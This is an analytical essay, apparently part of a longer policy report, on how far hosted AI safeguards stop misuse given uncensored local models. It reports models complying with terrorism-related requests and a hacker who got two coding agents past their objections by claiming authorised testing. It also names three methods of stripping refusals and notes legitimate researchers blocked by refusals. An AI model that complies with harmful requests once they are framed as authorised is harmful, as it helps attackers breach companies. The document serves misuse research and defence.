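Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. Each prompt was a single written question with no follow-up, and its stated purpose was harmful, neutral or harmless (research, for example).

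The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. When the stated purpose changed from harmful to research, with the technical content unchanged, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning with AI agents.

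Two of the open-weight models were public copies modified to remove refusals, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Including them lowers the average refusal rate. If every model was given about the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused roughly 61 per cent of them.

The benchmark also tested the objection that the same information is already publicly available. For each prompt, an AI agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one response about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. One response is a low threshold, since each model gave about 90. At least 11 of the 15 models must have been open-weight, because only four of the models tested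 were closed.

These results are better evidence about trained refusals in general than about *g*. The benchmark grades text and does not observe attackers, so it can't show whether anyone could have used the answers. A single question understates what a persistent person could get out of a model, but it also gives the provider no pattern of behaviour to notice and no reason to close an account.

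The benchmark does show that hosted models don't always have strong safeguards. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The same month, AISI and its American counterpart found that the safeguards on the hosted version of Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to write software exploits. Someone refused by one provider can try another, so *g* depends heavily on the least protected hosted model that is good enough for the task.

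### A hacker whom two hosted models helped

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) gives a detailed record of safeguards failing against a real offender, the unskilled hacker whom Uren cites. He had broken into a server and was using it as a base for further attacks. The server's owner copied his files and gave them to the researchers. The files included full logs of two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, covering more than 1,000 sessions and the breach of at least 14 companies.

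In those sessions Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. The hacker presented his work as authorised security testing and could usually get past an objection. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), his instructions were often vague, and Claude did most of the technical work. Most of the objections came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a genuine tester would have little reason to do. He eventually got a list of options, though nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

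He used models at least a generation behind the best available, and newer safeguards might have done better. OALABS Research also suggests that a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably have done the same work. If so, *c* is high for this kind of hacking. But since hosted models had already helped him, a local model would not have added him to the number of misusers.

One case can't show what share of misusers safeguards stop, and this one came to light because the hacker succeeded and was careless. Someone who gave up after a refusal would have left no stolen data and no server full of logs. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a larger collection of prompt logs that hackers accidentally exposed, but the collection has a similar problem. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels in those logs used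 mostly closed models and easily got round the models' safeguards. This shows that safeguards fail against some hackers. But the logs come from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so they will include few people whom the safeguards turned away at the start or who had already moved to local models.

Stricter refusals would stop more hackers but also block more legitimate security work. The OALABS researchers ran into several policy blocks themselves while building a tool to analyse the stolen logs. They oppose broader refusals for security work and doubt that even people can reliably tell an authorised test from a real attack. Help Net Security adds that such refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models. A provider that judges hacking requests only by their wording may therefore be unable to raise *g*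 much without refusing many honest customers.

### One refusal and many attempts

The same safeguards can stop most casual users but few persistent ones, because a curious or impulsive person may give up after one refusal, while someone set on doing harm may keep trying for weeks. In the invented cases below, a model refuses nine in ten harmful requests, and the person needs only one helpful answer.

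| Invented user | Share whom safeguards stop |
|---|---|
| Casual user who asks once | 90% |
| Persistent user who asks up to 20 times, with no bans | 12% |
| Persistent user with one account, when one refusal in five leads to a ban | 64% |
| Persistent user with three such accounts in turn | 27% |

If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Bans stop many more misusers, but only if the provider can recognise people who return. Assuming independence overestimates a persistent user's chance of success where the model refuses something consistently, and underestimates it where the user learns from each refusal.

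OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when the company bans someone for planning violence, it may also close their other accounts and try to detect new ones. Its record is mixed, and it missed a second account held by the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different AI models for different parts of their work.

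A refusal may also stop one task without stopping the person. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, a task that looks like ordinary office work.

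Some providers now treat first attempts and repeated ones differently. In November 2026 OpenAI announced warnings for ChatGPT users who try to find child sexual abuse material, aimed at those who might still stop. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning explains the consequences and points the user towards help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

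For the most serious harms, the persistent group matters more. Someone who gives up after one refusal would probably not have finished a biological weapon, and so hardly belongs in *U*. But a long project also gives a provider more chances to notice it. If monitoring had a 2 per cent chance each day of detecting and ending a harmful project, a one-day project would escape 98 per cent of the time and a 60-day project only about 30 per cent. Other things being equal, *g* should therefore be higher for weeks of laboratory coaching than for an afternoon of writing a scam. Casual users matter more for image abuse, because they need only one successful request to do harm.

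State-backed hackers are persistent and have ample resources. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Monitoring exposed the campaign only after a small number of the attacks had succeeded, so counting these attackers as stopped would overstate *g*. The group also had skilled members before it used Claude, which puts it among the experts whom the formula leaves out.

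### What the enforcement figures count

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, more than sixteen times the 690,000 it closed in the first half of 2025. Little of this increase may reflect growth in dangerous use. In explaining the earlier figure, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, so some of the increase may come from a broader count. Some may also come from more customers or better detection.

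Appeals give a rough check on mistaken bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed about one ban for every nine or ten of them. Most people whose accounts it closed did not appeal. Some had no case, but others may have found it easier to open another account or use another company's model, and a ban that someone can get round in a few minutes adds little to *g*.

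Reports about child abuse material are also a poor measure of how often safeguards stop a model from helping. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in those six months, 12,614 came from matching files to known abuse images. A match can expose an offender, but the user may have uploaded the image without asking the model to do anything harmful.

A smaller set of bans is more informative about hackers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had closed for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The share of users who posed at least a medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, according to HODL FM. Models may have been making hackers more dangerous, or Anthropic may have been getting better at finding the dangerous ones. To estimate *g*, Anthropic would also need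 to know how many misusers it missed, and how much help the banned users had received before it closed their accounts.

Some offenders are discovered only because companies share information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a scam operation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The group had used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling frauds and to impersonate police. If scammers use a local model, victims and other companies can still report the scam, but no AI provider can search its own records for the rest of the group.

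### Reports to the police

OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September 2026. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

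In two cases, referrals to law enforcement led to arrests. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local police, and they arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had described. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer after a similar referral because he had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty.

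No one can know whether either man would have carried out an attack. Neither seems to have needed a model to become capable of one, so they fall outside *U*. Monitoring can prevent harm that the formula doesn't count, by revealing the intentions of people who already have the means. Using a local model also removes this chance to detect them, even if the model teaches them nothing.

DW reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people eight months after OpenAI closed the attacker's account. OpenAI had seen a warning but did not alert the police, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised for that failure. Closing the account removed one source of help but did not affect the attacker's access to weapons or wish to use them.

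Victims and their families have since filed 37 lawsuits, and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that executives decided only to close the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026) notes that nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack. The column adds that a company that looks for danger in its users' conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks, which could discourage providers from looking.

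### Whether records deter people

Some people may never ask a hosted model for help because they fear leaving a record. They count towards *g* because a safeguard stopped them, but figures for refusals and bans don't include them.

The fear has some basis. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 government requests in the second half of 2025. Of these, 75 sought the content of accounts, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those. OpenAI reports 794 requests for the first half of 2026, including 146 for content. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic also volunteered two users' conversations to police within six weeks in late 2026. Brinsa, who runs an AI company, criticises Anthropic for publishing no threshold for such reports. Not knowing the threshold could keep cautious offenders away, but it could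 also discourage people in distress from talking about violent thoughts.

Many offenders are not cautious. The men in Florida and Brazil apparently discussed their plans at length on a service that could identify them. The hacker in the OALABS case asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it and later revealed his home internet address, which helped the researchers work out who he probably was. Police requests and arrests can deter only people who know about them and think they apply to a conversation that seems private.

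The people whom records deter are probably the most likely to turn to a local model, because they want privacy. Suppose safeguards stop eight people, six of whom give up when a model refuses and two of whom avoid hosted models for fear of the police. If only those two look for a local model, *a* is at most a quarter, even if anyone could run one. But people that careful may also be harder to catch, so a local channel that attracts few misusers could still attract some of the worst.

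### Stronger safeguards and restricted models

Official tests suggest that the best safeguards have become much harder to get past. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a way to override the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But it reports that the expert time needed to do this for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection still varies between companies.

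Specialists needed several hours, which is not long for a determined attacker, but they don't risk arrest when a provider notices them. A novice might need far longer or never succeed. The time matters less if someone who succeeds shares the method, at least until the provider learns of it and blocks it, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. Safeguards have probably improved most in biology, where a 60-day project also gives providers time to detect misuse. *g* may therefore be considerably higher in biology than the OALABS case suggests for hacking.

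Providers can also reserve their strongest models, or those models' most dangerous abilities, for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI does through Trusted Access for Cyber. Someone who talks a public model into helping still doesn't get the most permissive version. These programmes ease the difficulty OALABS describes, because a provider can ask who a customer is instead of guessing from the wording of a request whether a test is authorised.

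Ordinary customers face fewer checks. Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity in April 2026, but only for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Checking everyone's identity would make bans harder to get round, because a new identity is harder to get than a new account. It would also give more people who want privacy for innocent reasons a motive to use local models.

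Identity checks fail when someone other than the verified person uses the account. The hacker in the OALABS case had copied a working Claude installation from a software developer's server, and his files contained other stolen installations. A check on the developer would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI now requires Trusted Access members to use hardware-backed passkeys. These should make it harder to take over an account remotely, but they can't stop a verified member from misusing their own access.

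## How capable and how easy to run uncensored local models are

If hosted safeguards stop someone, they still need a local model that is good enough for the task (*c*), and they have to find and run it (*a*). At hacking, the strongest open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones but need far more memory than a laptop has. Models that fit on a laptop are weaker but very easy to get.

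### The gap in hacking ability

AISI based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate hacking tasks, the hardest of which require at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

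AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), likewise found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

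Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2 and published its weights on July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In a second test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on about half of the flaws.

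The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model was particularly good at adapting publicly known techniques to turn partial access to a system into a complete attack.

Moonshot's next model closed much of the remaining gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that, on a new simulated network with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. These differences mean little with so few attempts, but the results suggest that the two models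 are close.

By then, the best closed models had become more capable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could get through AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models got through it in every completed run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

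None of these simulated networks had people defending it. AISI cautions that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

### What the gap means for a misuser

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Someone misusing a model can't do that, so the best closed model may be less useful to them than its score implies. The safety organisation SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so it would have been more helpful to someone without special access.

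Estimates of the gap also depend on what people measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used this index to compare closed models with Z.AI's later model GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

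Open-weight models are closer to closed models on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a broad index of AI progress to find the first public closed model that matched each open-weight one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to prefer an American one.

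| Source | What the models did | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on harder simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |
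| Raschka, December 2026 | General tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Public benchmarks may overstate the capability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably closer to the gap on unfamiliar tasks.

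Even if the gap stays the same, *c* can rise. A misuser needs a model that can do a particular job, however much better the newest closed model is. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack. By the end of July, anyone could download the weights of a model that sometimes completed it. Nobody can withdraw those weights, so *c* cannot fall for a task of fixed difficulty. But hacking tasks get harder as defenders fix flaws and replace old systems.

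There is less evidence outside hacking. SaferAI's biology result suggests a similar lag, and open-weight models already score higher than experts on some written biology tests. But those scores did not predict how much models helped novices in a laboratory. So *c* could be low for a biological weapon even when the local model's answers are nearly as good as a hosted model's.

### From a server to a laptop

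Uncensored models are mostly much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026) found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that 41 per cent of the entries in its survey had between 3 and 8 billion weights, because models of that size run easily on laptops and consumer graphics cards. Kimi K3 is at least 350 times as large as those models.

| Model | Weights | Memory at half a byte per weight | Hardware that could hold it |
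|---|---|---|---|
| Most common uncensored sizes | 3 to 8 billion | 1.5 to 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | A good laptop |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | Two linked machines with 128 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A data-centre server |

These figures cover only the weights, and a model needs more memory for the conversation. Rounding the weights usually shrinks a model to a quarter of its original size, but Moonshot AI already stores Kimi K3's weights at about half a byte each, so a user can't shrink it that much again without losing more quality. Moonshot's documentation for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible hardware.

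Kimi K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each fragment of text. It therefore uses only about 104 billion weights at a time and runs much faster than its size suggests. But the next fragment may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them available. A user could store them on a laptop's drive and read in only what each fragment needs, which is about 52 gigabytes. If the drive reads 7 gigabytes a second, each fragment would take about seven seconds and a 500-fragment answer about an hour. That might be acceptable for a single question, but it would be far too slow for an agent that has to try something, read the result and try again hundreds of times.

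*The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter essay about local AI, says that a single home machine in 2026 has at most 128 gigabytes of memory and that enthusiasts link several machines together. Holding Kimi K3 would take eleven such machines, with almost no memory left over, or 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. At $2,500 a card, roughly the 2025 price, the cards alone would cost $110,000, excluding the computers needed to run them.

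GLM-5.3 is more practical to run than Kimi K3 because it has about a ninth as many weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model, with 320 billion weights, led open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. A small criminal group or a determined hobbyist could afford the hardware, so size alone is a weaker barrier to misuse for hacking than it would seem from Kimi K3.

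### Renting instead of buying

Few people need to own a server, because they can rent one. If a server large enough for Kimi K3 rented for $40 an hour, an illustrative figure, running it continuously for 60 days would cost $57,600, while running it for four hours a day would cost $9,600. The lower amount is within the budget of many of the terrorist plots that Zhang considered. The renter would still need the skill to set the model up.

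Buying answers from a company that already runs the model is cheaper still, because many customers share the same machines. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's December test cost about $42.

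Harder tasks cost more to run. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. That is a small sum for a criminal business, though it doesn't include the cost of getting a victim to open the malicious page.

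Someone who buys answers this way is using a hosted model, even though its weights are public. Running a very capable model with complete privacy still requires a lot of hardware, so it would be a mistake to take *c* from Kimi K3.1 Pro and *a* from a model that runs on a $400 laptop.

### How soon consumer hardware catches up

Small models are also improving as developers get more ability out of fewer weights. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

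Ahmad Osman, who works with local models, made a more recent and slower forecast in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). He predicted that a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, towards the end of 2027. This would be a future, more efficient model, since GLM-5.2 itself will never fit on such a card. GLM-5.2 was already four months behind Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tasks, so on this forecast, models on a gaming card would lag the best closed model by about 22 months.

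These figures differ by a factor of two or more, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI relied on general benchmarks, many of which are sets of questions, while GLM-5.2 is notable for long tasks in which a model has to plan and use tools. Small models seem to do better at answering questions than at sustained work. Osman also called the forecast conservative. A gaming card could run something like Mythos 5 by the middle of 2027 if the lag is a year, but not until the spring of 2028 if it is 22 months. Either date would give defenders more time than the four to seven months that separate closed models from the best open-weight ones, but only against people who have just a gaming card and can't rent a server.

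### What removing refusals does

People remove refusals in three main ways. They can retrain the model on examples with every refusal deleted. They can find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppress it, which needs no retraining. Or they can merge the weights of an uncensored model with those of another model, often to improve abilities such as reasoning. Until late 2025, the second method required understanding how models work internally. Weidmann's program Heretic then reduced it to a single command, according to 10a Labs.

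Altering a model's weights to remove refusals can make it worse at other tasks if done clumsily, because the same weights also hold its skills. Tests of uncensored models rarely reveal this damage because they mostly measure how often a model refuses. For example, one altered model with 24 billion weights had a reported refusal rate of 2.2 per cent.

Hackers may have little need for altered copies of models. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, without the testers having to modify or trick it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Hackers can therefore use the strongest open-weight models as published, without any loss of quality from altering them. An altered copy would make more difference on subjects such as explosives, which models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark usually refused to discuss.

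### Counting uncensored models

The supply of altered models is large and growing. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. The lab counted 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 copies repackaged by other people (mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers), 547 merged models and 178 sets of harmful training data.

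In the 22 months before Heretic appeared, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and Heretic accounted for roughly half of those. The number of people or groups publishing such models rose from about 640 to more than 1,055, most of whom had published only one.

In an earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much higher total of 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They started with 1,218 known uncensored models and used the links between models to find others. A model trained on data known to be harmful, or derived from an uncensored model, was probably uncensored too, even if it was not described that way. They checked a random sample of 84 and all were uncensored, so the error rate is unlikely to be much above 4 per cent.

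The two surveys counted different things. Lin and colleagues included compressed copies, merged models and duplicates in their total, while 10a Labs reported originals separately. With copies and merged models included, the 10a Labs total is 12,182, close to the earlier figure. But the match is partly a coincidence, because 10a Labs covered a later period and counted only models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Lin and colleagues also included models that never had safety training. Their most popular example, Mistral 7B, is a general-purpose model that its developer released without refusals for others to build on.

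Neither total measures how many distinct abilities the models have. Thousands of them are variations on a few families, mainly Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. If a misuser finds one good model, a thousand more of similar quality add almost nothing to *c*, though they may still add to *a*, since more copies in more formats make it more likely that one will run on a given computer.

### Why removing one copy achieves little

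The originals in the 10a Labs survey had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each. The copies sit in different accounts, so deleting an original doesn't remove them. Some models were copied far more than average. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine for each. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms, whose owners would have to act separately.

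Even thorough moderation would leave many models available. If moderators deleted 90 per cent of all copies, and each copy had the same chance of being missed, a model in three places would have a 27 per cent chance of surviving somewhere, and a model in ten places would have a 65 per cent chance.

Removing existing copies would not stop new ones from appearing either, because someone can strip the refusals again with one command as long as the original open-weight model is available. A government could not end the supply by controlling only its own developers, because 57 per cent of the entries came from Western models and 38 per cent from Chinese ones, and the two shares were nearly equal among recent uploads.

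Three accounts made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies, which is a weak point in the supply. The largest takes requests from the public and runs partly automatically. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which uncensored models are a minor part. The third, which made 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. If the other two also disappeared, fewer new models would appear in a form that runs easily on a laptop, at least until somebody replaced those accounts. Hugging Face might have to look for such accounts itself, since according to Lin and colleagues it acts against uncensored models only when users report them.

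### What downloads and applications reveal

Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each, including Mistral 7B with more than 19 million. Download counts are poor evidence of how many people use uncensored models, let alone misuse them. A server may download the same model every time it restarts, and a developer may download it again for each test. Businesses and researchers also use Mistral 7B for ordinary work that would never trigger a refusal. Downloads can also undercount users, because one person can share the file with others or run the model as a service for thousands.

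10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that requires a model without safeguards. The other 75 per cent could be used for lawful or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of the total, while security tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 per cent.

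A published project may have no users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. The malicious category is also broad enough to include projects that few people would consider a serious danger. But criminals who write their own tools have little reason to publish them, so the survey probably missed some of the projects that matter most.

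Developers were publishing about 30 of these projects a month in the middle of 2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models, and it coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install and start a model with one command. Of the projects, 43 per cent mention this service, and 30 per cent use one family of models that is available there by default. Most developers seem to take whichever uncensored model is easiest to install, so *a* may depend more on convenience than on how many models exist.

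Some of the projects spare users even the small effort of running a model themselves. The code in 110 of them refers to the messaging service Telegram, where a bot can pass users' questions to an uncensored model on someone else's computer.

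## Which models offenders have used so far

Many uncensored models are available, but that doesn't show that offenders use them. The cybercriminals whose conversations researchers have studied mostly preferred hosted models, while people who make child sexual abuse images and fear the police mostly chose local ones. The published totals for violent attacks don't separate hosted from local models. Each kind of offence is also discovered differently, which can make one channel look more common than it is.

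### What cybercriminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what members of underground forums say about AI. They searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language requests). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

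The researchers used software to sort the threads by subject and read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the subjects, and used a local model, gpt-oss-20b, to pick out 2,603 that seemed to concern AI coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model's selection alone would have been misleading, because it included the long threads about AI coding that the researchers had asked for but missed other uses that were much more common.

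Hughes and colleagues found that ChatGPT came up more often on average than any other product they searched for. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, never reached 25 threads at any one time. Services like it promised anonymity and no refusals, but most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Some users enjoyed getting a chatbot to talk about crime, usually in general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had learned to hack from a chatbot or used one to build working tools.

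People claiming to have developed one of these services admitted that it offered little more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. They said anyone could get similar results from the small open-weight model behind it. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), cited by Hughes and colleagues, studied 160 threads and also found very little successful use of such products.

Beginners in cybercrime can already buy ready-made scripts on forums or get them free, and they can rent whole services from other criminals, so they could carry out some attacks without understanding the software. Low-skilled users found AI coding tools less useful than these scripts. When the AI's code failed, they couldn't tell which part had broken or ask for the right correction. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary tasks they would once have looked up online. This suggests that *U*, the number of people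 a model would make capable, was small for common kinds of hacking, partly because so many people could already do them.

AI made more difference to fraud. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run social media bots and write to the victims of romance scams. They had automated much of this work long before, and they still had to do a lot by hand with the new tools. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

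Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 to see what had changed. From January, forum members took up Claude for programming on a large scale, as legitimate companies were doing. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished projects but couldn't make money from them. Use had risen sharply, but there was no obvious wave of capable newcomers.

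Forum discussions can miss people who succeed quietly. The unskilled hacker in the OALABS case used hosted models to breach at least 14 companies, although the forum evidence would lead us to expect such a person to fail. Hughes and colleagues argue that if many beginners were succeeding, guides and tools based on their methods would have appeared for sale, because AI attracts customers and a proven method brings prestige. This inference is reasonable for open forums but weaker for invitation-only groups, which the archive doesn't cover, and for communities that have moved to messaging services such as Telegram and Discord.

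Hughes and colleagues also describe how AI could create offenders by putting programmers out of work. Since mid-2025, forum members have increasingly worried about losing programming jobs to AI. If layoffs push skilled developers into fraud and hacking, the number of capable criminals will rise even if models refuse to help them. The researchers think this may turn out to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime.

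### Why criminals stayed with hosted models

Forum members paid for hosted models even though anyone can download an uncensored one for free. They bought and sold accounts on the main chatbots, asked for help getting around bans and looked for cheap premium subscriptions. In 2026, demand was strong enough for scammers to sell fake Claude access to other criminals.

They did this even though the safeguards were getting in their way. At first, forum members easily found wording that got past a chatbot's refusals, but after late 2024 such methods became scarce and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some people then turned to open models that run offline, where a successful method keeps working because nobody updates the model. This is *displacement*, misusers moving to another channel when one closes. However, Hughes and colleagues report that these models were generally much less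 useful, ran slowly and needed a lot of computing power. In the formula's terms, hosted safeguards were stopping some people (*g* was above zero), but for most of them a local model wasn't good enough (*c* was low).

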